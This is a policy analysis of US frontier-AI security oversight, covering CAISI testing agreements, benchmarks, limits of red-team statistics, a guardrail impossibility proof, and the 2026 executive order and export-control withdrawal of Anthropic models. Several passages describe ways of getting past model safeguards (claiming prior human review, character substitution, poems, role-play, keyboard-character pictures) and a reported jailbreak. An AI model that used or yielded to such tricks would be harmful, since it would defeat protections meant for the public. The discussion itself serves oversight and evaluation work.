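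The stakes are national for both utilities and AI developers, but AI developers have less reason to police one another. A utility can lose power because its neighbour was careless. An AI developer whose rival loses its model weights might suffer some reputational damage, or might gain customers. Much of the harm would fall on the public, as it would after a nuclear or chemical disaster, and the government wrote the rules for those industries.

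The pace of change is harder to deal with. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, that computing power would fall to about a fifteenth in the 31 months that the grid's monitoring rule took. A rule that requires a result, such as detecting intruders, would last longer than one that names particular techniques, which could be out of date before it came into force.

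AI also lacks the grid's long record of accidents. Congress gave NERC's standards legal force after decades of blackouts. Mitch and colleagues found little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing serious harm to society, so policymakers have to act largely on their beliefs about future risk. The chemical rules show that a government can regulate before a disaster happens, but they lapsed in 2023 when the law authorizing them expired.

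There is also no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Chemical regulators could go by how much of a hazardous substance a plant held. For AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest using the number of calculations that went into training, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶. This number is easy to check, but as algorithms improve, developers need fewer calculations to build an equally capable model. After 31 months at the earlier rate, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the new model would fall under the lighter rules of the next tier down.

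Standards for protecting models are incomplete too. The researchers compared 126 of RAND's recommended security measures with existing standards and found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how software uses a model's weights.

### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues offer four options, which differ mainly in how much power the government would have.

Under the strictest option, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator. Developers in the top tier would have to protect their models against hostile states, and government hackers would test those protections. Developers in the lowest tier could certify themselves. A company that failed an inspection would get perhaps 30 days to fix a critical problem or 90 days for a moderate one. If it didn't, the regulator could fine it, name it publicly or halt its work on frontier models.

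The suggested fines are much larger than the grid penalties above. They start at $100,000 for problems such as late incident reports. For systemic failures, they start at $10 million and could grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. The researchers suggest a cap of around 2 percent of annual revenue to protect smaller companies. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would reach its $20 million cap after two days, while one with $50 billion would take 198 days to reach its $1 billion cap. For the largest developers, the power to stop a training run may therefore be a stronger threat than fines.

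A second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers whose models federal agencies use. The government could introduce this faster because it would not need a new law, but developers could avoid the rules by not selling to the government. The top tier also looks unrealistic, because handling secret and top secret data would require the equivalent of RAND's level 5, which RAND considered unachievable in 2024. If the government applied that requirement strictly, it might have no eligible suppliers.

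In the third option, an industry consortium would write standards, approve outside auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. A member that failed to fix a problem could lose its certificate.

The last option is for the government to help developers with intelligence about attackers, background checks on staff and simulated attacks, without any common rules. This help could be valuable. US government hackers once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three. When chemical plants could check staff against a terrorism watchlist, the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But government hacking teams are short of staff, and a developer might not want officials inside its network.

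### The cost of rules and the case against relying on companies

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow even wealthy developers and give an advantage to competitors in countries such as China. Small firms would find the rules especially hard to meet. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees say that the security rules for military contractors keep them out of that market, and some have given up defence work. Small medical providers struggled to complete the risk assessments required by the health rules.

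In response, the researchers propose matching the burden to the risk and estimating costs before a rule takes effect. That would help, and few small firms can afford to train a model in the top tier. But the researchers' strictest option would also impose duties, though lighter ones, on developers well below the frontier, where small firms are more common.

One serious argument for self-regulation is that developers already want to protect their valuable secrets, and many have the money and skill to do so. But competition gives them a reason to cut corners, and former employees have described a lax attitude to security at some developers.

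A consortium might not solve this problem, because it would have to publish its members' failures, which could discourage companies from joining. Mitch and colleagues conclude from the grid and payment card cases that industry-led systems still depend on powers granted by government. The grid case supports this, since voluntary standards were not enough there, but the payment card case is less convincing because they also describe that industry as enforcing its own standard. The card industry can withhold access to its networks, which shops need in order to accept cards. An AI consortium would have nothing similar to withhold unless large customers, cloud providers or insurers insisted on its certificate.

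## Government testing agreements with AI developers

Since 2024, the US government has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. The agreements cover the models and set no minimum security standard for the companies. They also set no pass mark, so a developer cannot technically fail.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding,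 which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. SecureWorld reported that he presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre continued to test models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted, even though its new name suggested that it would put faster AI development ahead of safety. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the centre to work with leading American developers.

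On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the action plan and Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview probably hastened this expansion. The model had made the White House reconsider its opposition to security reviews, and in April Anthropic had given it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. A private company now had a tool that could help attackers break into banks or utilities, and other developers might soon build something similar. The government had announced testing agreements with only two of the five big American developers. The action plan had also called for cooperation with developers the year before, so Mythos was not the only cause.

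Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found no explanation for the removal, and neither the department nor the White House immediately replied to questions. The government renamed the centre again in the autumn, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

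### What a developer hands over

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary version might refuse to write an attack program, so testers wouldn't learn whether it could write one. With these versions, testers can see what a criminal could get from the model by bypassing its safeguards.

Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how well the safeguards work. When the centre tested Anthropic's safeguards, it found that users could get past them by claiming a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reported that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

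NIST doesn't specify in its announcements whether a developer gives testers a copy of the weights or access to a model that stays on the company's computers. A second copy would give thieves another target, and a copy without safeguards would be especially useful to them.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that they could not put into a public test. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes, so CAISI doesn't need its own specialist in every kind of weapon. The classified cyber tests under the June 2026 executive order are a separate process.

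By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That total gives little indication of how thorough the tests were or whether they changed any company's plans.

### What the published evaluations look like

CAISI's most detailed published evaluations are of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standardized sets of tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) published the results in May. Some appear below, beside those of two American models.

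| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (not fully public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, then finds the values that best fit all the results. The chance that the model solves the task is

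pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

CAISI then converted capability into points on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

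DeepSeek reported that the model matched American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results differed mainly because the two used different tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the result. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

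This evaluation was partly about competition with China. CAISI also compared the models' prices, and its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included a "CCP [Chinese Communist Party] alignment score". Neither exercise resembles a safety inspection with a limit the model must not exceed.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, comes closer to measuring danger. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, developed it with CAISI under a research agreement from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. For example, the same process might produce a useful material or a harmful one.

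Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent. Contrary to Scale's expectation, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. A test of chemical knowledge alone would have missed this apparent problem with safeguards.

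### The case for testing together

A company testing its own model might not recognize which answers would help someone build a weapon, because governments have information about attackers and weapons that companies are not allowed to know. Without the company's cooperation, officials could not test the model until it was on sale. They would also lack the help of the engineers who understand it, and a small agency would usually have far less computing power than the company.

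Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the joint work is meant to test its frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that good tests show whether systems are "working as intended" and help the company stay ahead of cyberattacks and other criminal uses. She said Microsoft would apply what it learned to how it designs and releases its products.

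DualChem shows how the government and a company can divide the work of testing. Scale contributed its experience in building tests, and the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and chose chemistry as the first subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could build more such tests in any field the government cared about, which would benefit Scale commercially.

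### Objections to the agreements

Some critics doubt that the tests are independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by testers they select. That is too strong, because CAISI is neither an AI company nor a tester selected by one. But outsiders can't use CAISI's findings to check a company's claims unless they can see those findings.

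Companies also gain from taking part. Ronald Lewis, of the security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that cooperation makes developers look responsible and increases demand for security products. A test can still be useful when the participants have mixed motives. The DeepSeek evaluation shows that an outside tester who chooses the questions can reach a less flattering result than the developer.

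CAISI's independence from politicians may be the bigger problem. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that a closer relationship could bring the centre more attention and money, which could happen even if it lost some freedom to publish bad news.

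CAISI is short of money. ABC News put its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Third Way put it at $15 million. Its leaders have also not stayed long. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

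CAISI can make up for some of this by borrowing experts from other agencies and working with companies such as Scale. But its own staff still have to decide what to test and judge whether the contractor did it well, and rapid leadership changes make that harder.

Secrecy is a third concern. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with CAISI and asked the White House to allow publication "to the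 extent possible".

The pause was incomplete or did not last. By early December, NIST's list of CAISI news included new guidance on testing and items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released after the order to stop. Neither model came from an American developer, so the public still learned little about the companies that had signed agreements.

CAISI has good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon could help somebody else design one. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make later scores meaningless. But CAISI could publish its methods and general conclusions without revealing the questions. Devin Lynch, the former White House cyber official, wanted CAISI to publish at least "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

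Developers can leave the agreements, which is the hardest objection to answer. A developer can also stay, receive a bad result and release the model anyway, because the agreements rely on voluntary improvements. A company that withdrew just before a risky release would attract suspicion and lose access to the government's expertise. Anthropic's repairs show that a voluntary test can lead to a real change, but it is unclear what would happen if a repair meant delaying a valuable product for six months. CAISI also lacks a permanent legal basis, which some bills in Congress would provide.

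### What a testing standard adds

Two competent testers can get different scores from the same model. CAISI found that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, tended to be lower than other evaluators'. It suspected that the gap came from differences in the instructions given to the model, the software around it and the amount of text it could process. A testing standard would specify such details, or at least require testers to report them, so that a low score is less likely to result from the test method. It would also let a government treat competing developers alike.

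NIST's centre has published draft practices for measuring uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know, and is taking comments until February 2027. In July 2026, NIST also launched a programme to compare AI models' performance, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

A public standard can use secret test questions. Fenkell said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the tests rather than the underlying skill. Scale therefore keeps DualChem's data private.

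Even a perfect standard would leave gaps. SecureWorld noted that CAISI's current work concentrates on software, while companies are starting to let AI agents run building systems and industrial equipment. More importantly for a security baseline, testing what a model can do does not show whether a thief could steal it, which can only be determined by inspecting the company.

### How much a clean result proves

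Suppose testers try *n* times to make a model help with something forbidden, and it never does. If the tries are independent and each has a true chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

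When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n.

| Tries without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes this would allow in a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

CAISI's hacking benchmark has 285 challenges. If a model solved none of them, the upper bound on its true success rate would be about 1 percent, and that bound would apply only to similar challenges. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. For a product with many millions of users, a 1 percent success rate could mean a great deal of harm.

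The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one request are not independent trials, because the same safeguard may stop them all. Real attackers also learn from each failure rather than picking requests at random, and they can repeat and share any wording that works. A method that testers never thought of might therefore succeed almost every time, no matter how many test attacks had failed.

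CAISI limited how much text each model could process on its hacking challenges, which kept the comparison fair, but an attacker with more money could let a model work for much longer.

### NIST's proof and one-time certification

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a model from giving out forbidden information. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

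The argument imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. It then runs as follows:

1. A policy that bans some prompts must ban infinitely many, because a user can always make a banned prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Take the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only a finite number of programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many banned prompts.
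3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A short program could then search through all banned prompts and all proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
4. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print.

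This is a contradiction, so there are true statements about banned prompts that the checker can never verify.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The proof alone does not establish this, because it concerns how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, but the model would be useless. The practical conclusion depends at least as much on how many kinds of requests a useful model must answer and how many ways people can disguise a harmful one. A question about how people break banks' encryption might come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers have also hidden requests in poems, role-play and pictures made of keyboard characters.

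Vassilev also offers a version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. Even with that limit, testing every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Attackers can't learn from the proof which prompts will work, so defenders can still make attacks harder. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

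A certificate declaring a model permanently safe from misuse would therefore be misleading. An accurate certificate could state which version the testers attacked, their methods and how much effort they made. It could expire after a fixed period or when the developer changed the model. CAISI's agreements already allow testing after release, which suits this approach better than a single inspection before launch.

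## The June 2026 executive order and its enforcement

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a pre-release government review of AI models with strong hacking abilities. Developers take part voluntarily, as they do under CAISI's testing agreements. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Much of the argument since has been about whether a review is really voluntary when the government has that power.

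### What the order provides

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals largely with defence against hackers. For example, it requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Section 3 covers the models themselves. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows:

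1. The three agencies develop a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
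5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

A power company, for instance, could use the model to find holes in its own software before attackers had an equally good tool.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. If a developer wanted its partners to start on 1 October, it could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no date for the public release, so ordinary customers might wait much longer than a month.

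The order plainly has the NSA's director decide the threshold, but it is less clear about who decides whether a particular model is covered. A developer with a new model approaches "the Federal Government", and the order doesn't name an agency. The Federation of American Scientists assumes that the director makes both decisions. That seems likely in practice, since few other officials would have the expertise to apply a secret hacking test.

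The order has several gaps as a security baseline. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon isn't covered unless it is also good at hacking. Nothing happens automatically to a covered model, because the order sets no standard its safeguards must meet. The order also doesn't require developers to protect their weights. Its only security conditions apply to the government's access, which must be protected against hackers, disloyal insiders and leaks of trade secrets.

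Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a licensing law; section 5 expressly preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. Section 5 also rules out any new right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the disclaimer.

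### The August framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies most affected, reviewed a draft of the framework and sent in edits in late July, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. A White House official said the administration was talking to many more companies. On 4 August officials went over the finished framework with industry at closed meetings, and companies that were not invited still did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

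Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest description of the framework. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. This wording could cover more than the hacking skills that the order asked agencies to measure. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the 30-day review. During the review, models stay in high-security storage, fewer employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.

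Of the framework's known provisions, these storage rules come closest to a security requirement. They protect a model for at most a month, but a thief could steal it from the developer at any time after training. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. The government learns more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to fix a serious problem.

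The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and says it is not intended to restrict them after release. Sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that officials might include them later. The exclusion looks backwards on safety grounds. Open models have more need of testing before release because nobody can recall them, whereas a company can switch off a closed model if testers missed something. Including them would be difficult in practice because Chinese companies make the best open models and have no reason to submit them to Washington. A source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". American developers of open models do have that incentive, so the framework could have covered them.

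### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, shortly after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own staff. Lutnick gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the News Times (2026).

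*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off all users, including Americans.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only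 a few minor software flaws. The company also said that the government already knew about those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports two further explanations. Some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the order as part of the administration's wider quarrel with Anthropic, which began over limits on the Pentagon's use of its models.

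Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. When a member asked about a reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said that such letters did not require review by other departments, and that no other department had reviewed this one.

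Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the test results. But if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing only Anthropic's models did little to stop attackers from finding them. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. If Sacks was right about how serious the jailbreak was, a quick withdrawal was much easier to justify, though the government still owed the company an explanation.

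### How an export control can reach an online model

US export rules apply to technical information as well as goods. If a company in California shows a controlled design to a foreign engineer who works there, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export.

Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

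*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person in the world.

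The more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreign customer uses its model. The customer types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

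One of the government's two main replies is that a foreign company could train an imitation on the model's answers, so access might eventually give away much of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed export rule doesn't cover that version. The possibility of a slow and difficult reconstruction has therefore not been enough in the past to bring something under the rule.

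Rozenshtein raised the other reply, that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. A working attack program could count as information necessary for a cyberattack tool. This would give officials a reason to control dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including for uses such as recipes and homework.

The government's legal case is strongest for foreign employees who can access the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But banning those employees could lock out some of the engineers needed to repair the safeguards. The legal basis looks weak for ordinary customers, though this weakness made little difference in June because Anthropic obeyed within hours. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

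Mayer Brown described a more orderly method. Once officials know which technical features of a model worry them, BIS could publish a control that applies to any model with those features, so developers would know the limits in advance.

### What ended the restriction

The government lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). An annex listed the partners. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

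According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". Diversion means a product reaching someone who shouldn't have it. Both models returned on 1 July.

The June 26 letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further detail, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that, when the models returned, the company said it would give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity and a shared plan for responding to jailbreaks.

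An agreed severity score for jailbreaks could be the most useful result of the episode. No safeguards stop every attack, so a rule against all jailbreaks would ban almost every useful model. A score would let officials distinguish a jailbreak that reveals a few known bugs from one that produces working attack programs. But the companies would be designing the scale the government might use to judge their products, and officials would still have to decide which score justifies withdrawing a model.

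### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It said the government had asked for the limit and knew who the partners were, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The company had expected a staggered launch, but not a limit of around 20 partners or government approval of each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

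| Model | What officials did | Who could use it | When wider access came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for all foreign nationals | Nobody from 12 June | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Required a licence for all foreign nationals | Nobody from 12 June, listed partners from 26 June | 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch | About 20 partners from 26 June | After government approval, reported on 8 July |

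OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. The model therefore went through much the same sequence as the order describes, first a government preview and then trusted partners, more than a month before the framework was ready.

### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, thinks the government has started to license AI models without admitting it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The framework is unpublished, and it is unclear which models it covers, who has seen it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

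He had set out the argument at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. The action against Anthropic also served as a threat to everyone else. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and in July it waited for what Axios called a "green light" before launching the model broadly.

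The GPT-5.6 case supports this argument only in part. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut off its models. Fear of export controls therefore can't explain why OpenAI started cooperating. That fear may explain why the company accepted restrictions it had not expected and openly disliked.

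The administration maintains that the system is voluntary. Trump called it that in the order and rejected "overly burdensome regulation", and the order's disclaimer rules out licensing under section 3.

Kessler's testimony is harder to reconcile with that position. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, an official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. He thus presented export controls as the penalty for staying out of a voluntary programme.

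Conner's description therefore fits large developers of closed models well. They can release a model without asking permission, but they know the government may make them withdraw it within hours. The description fits less well for developers of open models, which the framework leaves out, and for companies with less advanced systems. The largest developers also lack some protections that a normal licensing law would give them, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

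Conner writes that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that presidents may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he worries about what a president could do with this power in secret. For example, the White House could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and refuse the Democrats. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nothing in the order would prevent it.

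He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with court review and compulsory disclosure. Congress might also be able to overrule the president. Anthropic's position is similar. On the day it received the letter, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Several bills in Congress contain emergency powers of this kind.

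### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Even in a well-run review, no outside expert would be in a position to notice if the agency's benchmark missed an important hacking skill.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are independent organizations that work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff who understand cybersecurity. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no stake in whether a particular model was covered. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they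 do when they approve cloud services under FedRAMP.

This would be an improvement, because a second group of experts could catch technical mistakes without the government publishing the test. It would protect less against political pressure, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would also choose the assessors and pay for much of their other work. An assessor that depends on the department might hesitate to contradict it. Reviews would also take more time and money, although the Federation of American Scientists considers the cost manageable.

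Its other proposal is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. The order gives no such criteria. With them, a regional power company could see whether it qualified and what it needed to change if it didn't. Public criteria would also make favouritism easier to detect, since a rejected applicant could compare itself with the organizations on the list. This seems the easier of the two proposals to adopt, because the criteria need not reveal anything about the classified benchmark.

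### The senators' questions

On 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials about the restrictions. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, so that the government could not cite secrecy to avoid the general questions.

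They asked which agencies decide, by what standards and under what legal authority, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmark. They also asked whether an affected company would get notice of a restriction and a chance to offer technical evidence, how soon officials would decide, and whether the company could appeal. Anthropic had none of this before its models went offline.

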